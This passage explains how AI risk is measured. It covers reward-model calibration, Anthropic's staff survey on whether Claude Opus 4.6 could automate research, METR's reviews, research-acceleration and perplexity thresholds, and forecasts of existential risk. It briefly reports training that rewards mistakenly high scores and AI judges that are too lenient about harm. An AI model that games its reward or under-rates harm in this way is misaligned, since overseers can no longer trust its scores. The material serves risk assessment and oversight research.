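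A cost model's scores depend on which answers raters count as harmful. In Kim and colleagues' study of harms to disabled people, 13% or 40% of answers were harmful, depending on how disputed answers were counted. A cost model trained on the stricter labels would give costs roughly 1.5 points higher than one trained on the more lenient labels, even if both ranked the answers in the same order.

### Letting raters reject both answers

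Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build the absolute judgement into the comparison. The rater can choose either answer or reject them all, and the model treats rejection as one more option with a score of exactly zero. An answer's score is then

$$R(x,y) = \log P(\text{choose } y) - \log P(\text{reject all})$$

If raters choose an answer 60% of the time and reject everything 20% of the time, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive score means that raters are more likely to choose the answer than to reject the whole set. Giving raters the option to reject everything adds little to their work. Wang and colleagues' raters already had the option "Neither response is valid", but the researchers excluded those judgements from the training data, even though they were the raters' clearest statements about absolute quality.

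The meaning of zero still changes with the prompt. Rho and Lee assume that people demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one, so zero means "good enough for this request". That threshold works for a company deciding when to pass a customer to a human agent, but less well as a limit on risk, because raters might accept a small chance of serious injury in one context and reject a clumsy sentence in another.

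Rebalancing the training data can also easily shift the zero point. Suppose raters reject both answers in 10% of cases, and a developer who wants balanced data repeats those cases until they make up half the total. Every score then drops by log 9, or about 2.2, so an answer that should score 2 falls below zero. Rho and Lee warn against such rebalancing, though it wouldn't change the order of the answers.

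Even when a score of zero marks the line between unacceptable and acceptable answers, a developer can still accept the best of a bad set, because the scores contain errors. Suppose each unacceptable answer has a 5% chance of getting a positive score by mistake. If the chatbot writes 32 unacceptable answers and the mistakes are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets a positive score, in which case a developer who picks the highest-scoring answer will accept an unacceptable one.

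Rho and Lee observed this in an experiment with a small model that wrote film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the rater, and "acceptable" meant positive in tone. Going from one candidate to 32 improved the average quality of the chosen review, but the number of unacceptable reviews that the system approved rose from 104 to 210. They then raised the required score as the number of candidates grew and checked the reviews in two batches of 16. This cut the number to 63 and lowered average quality only slightly. This shows the method can work when raters follow the assumed model exactly, as simulated raters do. Real people who reject answers for inconsistent reasons would be a harder test.

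### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters could also compare the better drain answer with the better cat name. The amounts added to the two prompts no longer cancel, so the choice helps determine which prompt's answers should score higher. Enough of these comparisons, linking all the prompts, would leave one arbitrary constant for the whole scale instead of one per prompt. If raters consistently chose the cat name as the safer answer, that would rule out models A and C.

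Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, since the reward model predicts scores from the text anyway. But comparisons across prompts can be strange, and few people could say whether a good sonnet is better than a correct tax calculation. It is easier to say which answer could do more harm, which is close to what the judges in Lei and colleagues' *UtilityBench* decided.

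Reward models are the only fix here that requires only comparisons from people. Their scores have no meaningful zero, so Lei and colleagues still had to choose the cost of the median question themselves.

### Sorting answers into quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single open-ended score with a probability for each whole number from 1 to 9. If p⁺(s) is the probability that the chosen answer deserves an s, and p⁻(t) the probability that the rejected one deserves a t, the model's probability for the rater's choice is

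$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p^+(s) \sum_{t<s} p^-(t)$$

The final score is the average of the nine numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Comparisons don't determine where an answer belongs on this scale, even though it has a top and a bottom. A model that puts all its probability on 4 for one answer and 2 for the other predicts the rater's choice exactly as well as a model that puts it all on 8 and 6.

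The method therefore labels each answer in part of the data as bad, normal or good, and training pushes that answer's probabilities towards scores of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively.

 The remaining data can consist of ordinary comparisons, which keeps the cost down.

The labels made the model's absolute ratings more accurate but barely changed how well it ranked answers. For the version with 32 billion parameters, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 73.9% with the labels and 74.2% without them. Calibration error, which measures whether the model put answers in the right quality level, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. On 100 answers that experts had picked as good and 100 they had picked as bad, the labels also moved most of the good answers into the 7–9 range and most of the bad ones into the 1–3 range.

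These cases were deliberately clear, but a developer's hard decisions concern answers in between. For general topics, an AI model supplied the quality labels and people made simple corrections, so the scale partly reflects how that model rates quality. Several of the studies of AI judges found that they can be more lenient than people when judging harm, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn the same leniency.

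### Fitting scores to outcomes

Recalibration avoids asking anyone for an absolute judgement. A developer who knows which past answers led to harm can fit

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,r(x,y)$$

where p is the probability of harm, and then read a risk from any score. This is the same kind of formula that corrected doctors' estimates of death. It can work well where results are easy to check, such as whether code passes its tests.

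With an ordinary reward model, though, the different zeros distort the risk estimates. Suppose that 8% of users who follow the drain answer with the open window are injured, as are 12% of those who follow the other, and that the cat names injure nobody. Model A gives a 3 to the better answer in each pair and a 2 to the worse one. If the four answers are equally common, the formula will give a risk of 4% for every answer that scores 3 and 6% for every answer that scores 2. Both figures are calibrated on average, but they understate the risk of the drain answers by half and overstate that of the cat names. The developer needs to put the prompts on a common scale first, using labels or comparisons across prompts, or fit a separate formula for each type of prompt.

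Outcomes are scarce, as in any check on rare harms. Developers without them may ask experts to judge which answers would have caused harm, but any error in the experts' sense of absolute risk then carries over into the formula.

A fitted formula can also go out of date as soon as the developer uses it. Training rewards the chatbot for high scores, including scores that are high by mistake, so new answers that score 3 may be more dangerous than old answers that did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour of the chatbot it trains, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute value. To estimate risk, the developer would have to collect outcomes again from the newly trained chatbot, which means letting some people use it before anyone knows how dangerous its answers are.

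## A staff survey used to rule out a dangerous capability

To judge how dangerous a new model is before anyone gets hurt, many AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger required safeguards or a halt. Ability is easier to test than harm because a company can give a model tasks before releasing it, but someone still has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, based this decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

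### The threshold and the sixteen answers

The threshold came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for when stronger safeguards are due. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The concern is that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) describes the threshold as very high, because a researcher has to manage long projects as well as the short tasks that AI handles well.

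This threshold is well designed in one respect. Anthropic's staff know what an entry-level researcher can do, so they can judge whether the model is better or worse than a familiar standard. The comparison is still awkward, because a model can write code faster than most researchers but be much worse at noticing that a month of work has gone in the wrong direction.

Anthropic could use tests to rule out the capability in earlier models, because a model that fails at short research tasks can't do a researcher's whole job. By February, though, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the threshold below which Anthropic could easily rule the capability out. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model can replace a researcher, so the results no longer showed whether the model had the capability. Anthropic fell back on the survey and on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex work.

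According to Anthropic, none of the 16 participants believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the improvements expected soon in its scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions). Some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. There was some support for this view, since an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test.

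In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used this evidence to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The company had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on a subjective assessment like the survey. Each report would meet the standard required for models above the threshold.

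### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined the argument with access to unpublished material, including the survey questions. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to support it.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher (L4) at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

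Five of the 16 participants initially chose something else. Anthropic messaged them directly and then reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. In METR's view, an accurate summary would have been that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review but removed it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

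METR also objected to how Anthropic reasoned from the survey to its conclusion. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous speed-up, because AI could run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic had also given no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, where automation could be dangerous too. METR thought Anthropic was probably right about this but wanted it to explain why.

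METR still agreed that the risk was very low because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Under the terms of the pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it did not, and METR reports no redactions.

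### A bad questionnaire or bad judges?

Several of these faults were in the questionnaire. Sixteen people would have ticked the same box whether they each put the chance of crossing a threshold for catastrophic risk at 0.1% or at an alarming 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting staff write any percentage.

The wording may have encouraged low answers too. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the safeguard level that crossing the threshold would trigger) and told staff at the top of the form that the survey was a main input to the decision. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem and asked for neutral wording.

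Following up with only the five people who gave higher answers could bias the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Some of them had thought the threshold was easier to meet than it was. Some of the other eleven may have thought it was harder, but Anthropic didn't ask them. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

The sample was also small. If Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all of them had answered "unlikely" without any follow-up, as many as 17% of the whole staff might still have disagreed (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A larger survey would measure more precisely how common an opinion is at Anthropic, but even a common opinion can be wrong.

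A better survey form can't fix that second kind of fault. If Anthropic had offered the "<1%" box and all 16 people had ticked it, their answers would have shown that the risk was below 1% only if their stated probabilities were calibrated at that level. Checking this would take hundreds of similar forecasts with known outcomes. The American practitioners could have given a lower number for the risk of breast cancer, but they put it at 5% when the evidence supported 0.2–0.3%.

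The staff also had to imagine scaffolding that did not exist yet. Two employees could agree on what Opus 4.6 had done so far and still give different answers because they pictured different tools, much as two jurors can agree on blame but award different damages. METR especially doubted that people could judge the most a model might do with better tools when they hadn't spent much time with that model.

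### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's doubts about the judges came largely from its own experiment. Between February and June 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug, that they intended to do anyway. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools, paid the developers $150 an hour, and compared how long the tasks took.

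Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119, but the developers' impression corresponds to about 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of roughly 1.5. If experts can be this wrong about work they have just done, it is hard to rely on their guesses about someone else's job in three months' time.

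In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that this time AI cut the original developers' time by 18% (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more), though neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR doesn't trust these figures much. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

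METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its figures, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. METR assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, though it warns that their self-reported speed-ups can be quite unreliable. It is sensible to rely on their ranking more than their estimates, but the trial can't confirm that the ranking is right, since nobody did the missing tasks both with and without AI.

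The trials are only indirect evidence about the Opus 4.6 survey, because the developers estimated time saved, while Anthropic's staff judged whether a model could do a whole job. The direction of the error also fits METR's argument poorly. The 2025 developers overestimated AI, and if Anthropic's staff shared that bias, they would have overstated what Opus 4.6 could do and the survey would have erred on the side of caution. That trial is a good reason to distrust the staff's numbers, but it doesn't suggest that the true risk was higher.

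### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Anthropic's survey also asked employees how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times their normal output. Some of this spread must be real, since people do different work, but it may also reflect different ideas of what "productive" means. In a later survey, METR (2026) tried to separate two of these ideas by asking about the value of people's work apart from its speed. For example, a programmer who uses AI to write unnecessary tests works faster but doesn't produce much more value.

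Staff later reported a productivity gain of about fourfold from the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the survey mostly captures "vibes" and doesn't correspond clearly to any particular kind of gain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that by the autumn employees were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold. The reported gains rise with each generation of models, as one would expect if staff can tell which model helps them more, but that pattern doesn't show whether the twelvefold figure is accurate.

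Counting output instead of surveying staff doesn't fully solve the problem, because people still have to judge what the output is worth. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

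### Ability measured in hours of human work

METR's best-known measure of AI ability, the time horizon, has a unit that doesn't come from anyone's impression. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)}$$

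Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is how sharply the model's success rate falls each time the task doubles in length, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so a model with a four-hour time horizon has an even chance at tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with tasks in place of opponents, except that each task's difficulty is already known. The recorded times are anchors that fix the scale's zero and unit.

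A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, but the same curve gives the horizon for any success rate. Suppose β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is four hours. The log-odds of an 80% success rate are 1.386, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The task must therefore be about five times shorter, which makes the 80% horizon roughly 48 minutes.

The method becomes imprecise when a model can do nearly everything in the set. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and that models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set by early 2026. With few failures left, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks and METR has to extrapolate. Small differences in the results then matter enormously. For example, imagine a model that attempts 20 eight-hour tasks, and keep β at 0.6:

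| Eight-hour tasks completed | Success rate | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 40 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 101 hours |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 240 hours |

Three more successes raise the estimate from one working week to six. In practice METR also has to estimate β, which adds to the uncertainty. Models can still be ranked fairly well in this region, since completing 19 tasks is better than completing 16, but the estimated number of hours means little.

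This is a serious limitation for the threshold that Opus 4.6 had to stay below. An entry-level researcher's projects can last weeks or months, so testing whether a model can take over the job would require tasks that long, and METR would have to pay people to spend months on them. Even then, well-defined tasks leave out much of a job, such as working out what a colleague wants. METR is studying how well success on such tests carries over to real work.

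### A threshold for the speed of progress

A company can also watch for the consequence it fears. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automating research is a plausible cause.

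The usual measure here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. According to notes on the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it places models and tests on a common scale even when no model has taken every test. The index estimates the tests' difficulty from the models' results, so the scale's zero and unit are conventions. Epoch AI estimates that leading models improve by about 0.6 units a year on one version of the scale, while single models score well over 100 on Anthropic's version.

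A ratio of two speeds, which compares the company with its own past, avoids this problem. Adding 50 to every score leaves the yearly gains unchanged, and doubling every score doubles the gains both before and after the speed-up, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio still requires that a point at the top of the scale represent as much progress as a point lower down, which is doubtful when models already get nearly all the test questions right.

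METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure this speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. For about eleven weeks from mid-August, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI. METR received no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

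METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. The index scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

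METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. But readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

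An acceleration of two sounds inconsistent with employees who say that they work twelve times faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that the numbers may fit. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so to double progress overall the methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

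$$\text{speed-up in methods} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up in labour}}$$

and labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten, because each further improvement is harder to find.

This is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff are better judges of their own speed than METR's developers were, because it depends on how much labour matters relative to experiments, which nobody has measured well. Under the equal split, where labour has an exponent of 0.5, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods requires 6.25 times the labour. If labour mattered somewhat more, with an exponent of 0.6, the speed-up would require 4.6 times the labour, and with an exponent of 0.4 it would require 9.9 times.

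When a threshold is a number, a small error near it can change whether it appears to have been crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company said that exceeding two seemed plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

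Nobody could distinguish 1.97 from 2 with the measurements available. When Anthropic first filed to go public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra judged from METR's findings that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

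A firm measurement of a doubling may come months after the doubling has happened, so it is reasonable to let expectations count. But this again makes the threshold depend partly on the judgment of Anthropic's staff. This time their judgment led the company to accept that it had crossed the threshold, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation than it would be if they had concluded that it hadn't.

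### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Anthropic's thresholds refer to its own researchers and its own past, so other companies can't easily adopt them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure on November 22. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that companies should track how well their models do this.

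Models read text in fragments called tokens. If a model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over N tokens, and its perplexity, are

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

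Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each further limit would have its own condition.

Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 1,000 on the same file. If one company divides the file into 1,250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80, and if the other divides it into 1,600, its loss per token is 0.625. The second model would look much closer to a limit of 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this if both companies used the same file, but at present each measures loss on its own private code.

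Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's losses and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures show that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warned that if developers capped only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

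Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capability index still rose about half as fast over time as those of the best downloadable models (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since companies under a cap would work harder on everything else.

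Even a perfectly standardised loss wouldn't show where to put the limit, just as a precise exam score doesn't show where to set the pass mark. OpenAI can interpret a loss of 0.76 because it saw what its models could do at that level. For losses of 0.68 to 0.70, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" but doesn't know what they will be.

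## Probabilities of catastrophe and the risk thresholds that need them

Companies limit what their models can do to limit the harm that might follow. A risk threshold does this directly, by setting a maximum probability for a given loss. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. An AI company might similarly decide that a new model must not raise the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

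### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. If a company refuses to release any model that can guide a novice through making a virus, it still hasn't decided how much risk it will accept, so nobody can tell whether the rule is too strict or too loose. A company that sets an acceptable level of risk in advance also finds it harder to rationalize a convenient answer later, and it can divide its safety budget consistently between dangers.

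Using a risk threshold requires estimating the risk, and Koessler and colleagues call current estimates highly unreliable. They warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Choosing the limit also means deciding how much harm to accept in return for AI's benefits, which cannot be settled by forecasting. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would work out which capabilities would push the risk past its limit, then test its models for them.

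This compromise still depends on a risk estimate, because the company has to judge how much harm a given ability would cause. But it can make that judgment once, in advance, instead of before every release, when money depends on the answer. If the estimate is ten times too low, the error affects every later decision, however well the company tests its models.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the agreement let them define these by model capabilities instead of estimated risk. More than a year later, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks still set limits on capabilities and not on the risks themselves.

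Regulators have been just as cautious. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The amount of computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The Act also calls for measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks, but it sets no maximum probability. The American standards agency NIST recommends that companies define their "risk tolerances" but gives little guidance on how. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies to decide what risks the public should bear.

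### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If a regulator set a limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe, it would need someone to estimate that chance. The best-known attempt at such an estimate is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. They made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another.

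According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives medians for catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

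| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio between the groups' estimates is smallest for the most likely outcomes and reaches 200 for the least likely, extinction by 2030 (0.0001% versus 0.02%). In percentage points, the gap instead shrinks as outcomes become less likely, and is smallest for extinction by 2030. The ratio matters more for a risk threshold, since a limit of 0.001% would fall between those two estimates and the groups would disagree about whether the risk exceeds it.

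The groups agreed much more about priorities. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second for the $50 billion.

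The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), so their preference for giving extra money to AI does not show agreement on which risk is biggest. They may have favoured AI because they thought other people were neglecting it, which would explain why nuclear war came first only on the question that assumed no existing spending.

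Even the order of the risks is less settled than it may seem. The figures don't quite support Hadshar's claim that the superforecasters and the philosopher Toby Ord agree on the ratios between extinction risks, though not on their size. In Hadshar's account, both rate AI as about ten times as dangerous as nuclear war, and nuclear war as about ten times as dangerous as natural causes.

| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
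|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.01% |

Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, and the superforecasters put it at about five times. Both rank AI highest, but they disagree about the order of the other risks. Ord considers engineered pathogens far more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider them less dangerous. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, because Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential, not just extinction.

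In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

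The organisers could not reward accuracy on questions that nobody can settle until 2050 or 2100, so they paid bonuses to participants who best predicted what the others would forecast. The top fifth on this measure gave lower chances of extinction from AI by 2100: 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. These lower figures may be better, but scores on this measure depend on knowing other people's opinions. Superforecasters did well mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

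The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People who choose to study the end of the world probably think it is likelier than most people do. This could have made the experts' estimates too high, or the experts could have become worried for good reason after looking closely at the danger.

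### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed the public, and the results pose a more serious problem for anyone using such numbers. In the first survey, the median answers from 912 college graduates were a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI, close to the answers of the tournament's participants.

The researchers then asked the same group again in a different format. They gave about ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they asked people to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

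The estimated chance of extinction from all causes had fallen by a factor of 750,000, and the estimated chance of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. Yet AI accounted for 40% of the total risk the first time and 50% the second. The order of the two estimates is uninformative, because extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes, but AI's share could have changed a great deal and it changed little. If the limit for the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000, the first estimate of the total risk would be 500 times the limit and the second would be 1,500 times below it.

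The researchers changed two things at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 5% | Not reported |
| With examples of rare events | Not reported | 1 in 15 million |

The answer format alone could affect people's estimates. People see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where most numbers lie between 5 and 95, and odds of one in many millions in lotteries. Someone who just means "very unlikely" might write 1% in one format and one in a million in the other. The examples could also have accounted for most of the difference. To separate the two effects, researchers would need data for the two empty cells of the table.

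If the examples caused the drop, they may have corrected people's answers or biased them. Lightning deaths, which are officially recorded, can serve as an anchor. Karger, the institute's research director, tried this with his interviewer, Rodriguez, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Rodriguez first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. When Karger mentioned the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the correct answer was about 1 in 50,000, so the error shrank from at least twentyfold to a factor of 1.4.

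This anecdote is encouraging, but the same examples can also cause anchoring bias. When the institute removed the rarest examples and asked the public again, several people gave the lowest number still on the list. They may have been choosing whatever stood for "extremely unlikely", in which case the researchers' choice of examples largely determined their answers. Comparing bee stings with lightning is also much easier than comparing either with the end of humanity.

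No published test appears to show whether experts would change their answers this much. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but the effect could still be large. If the new format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% for AI would become about 1 in 33,000.

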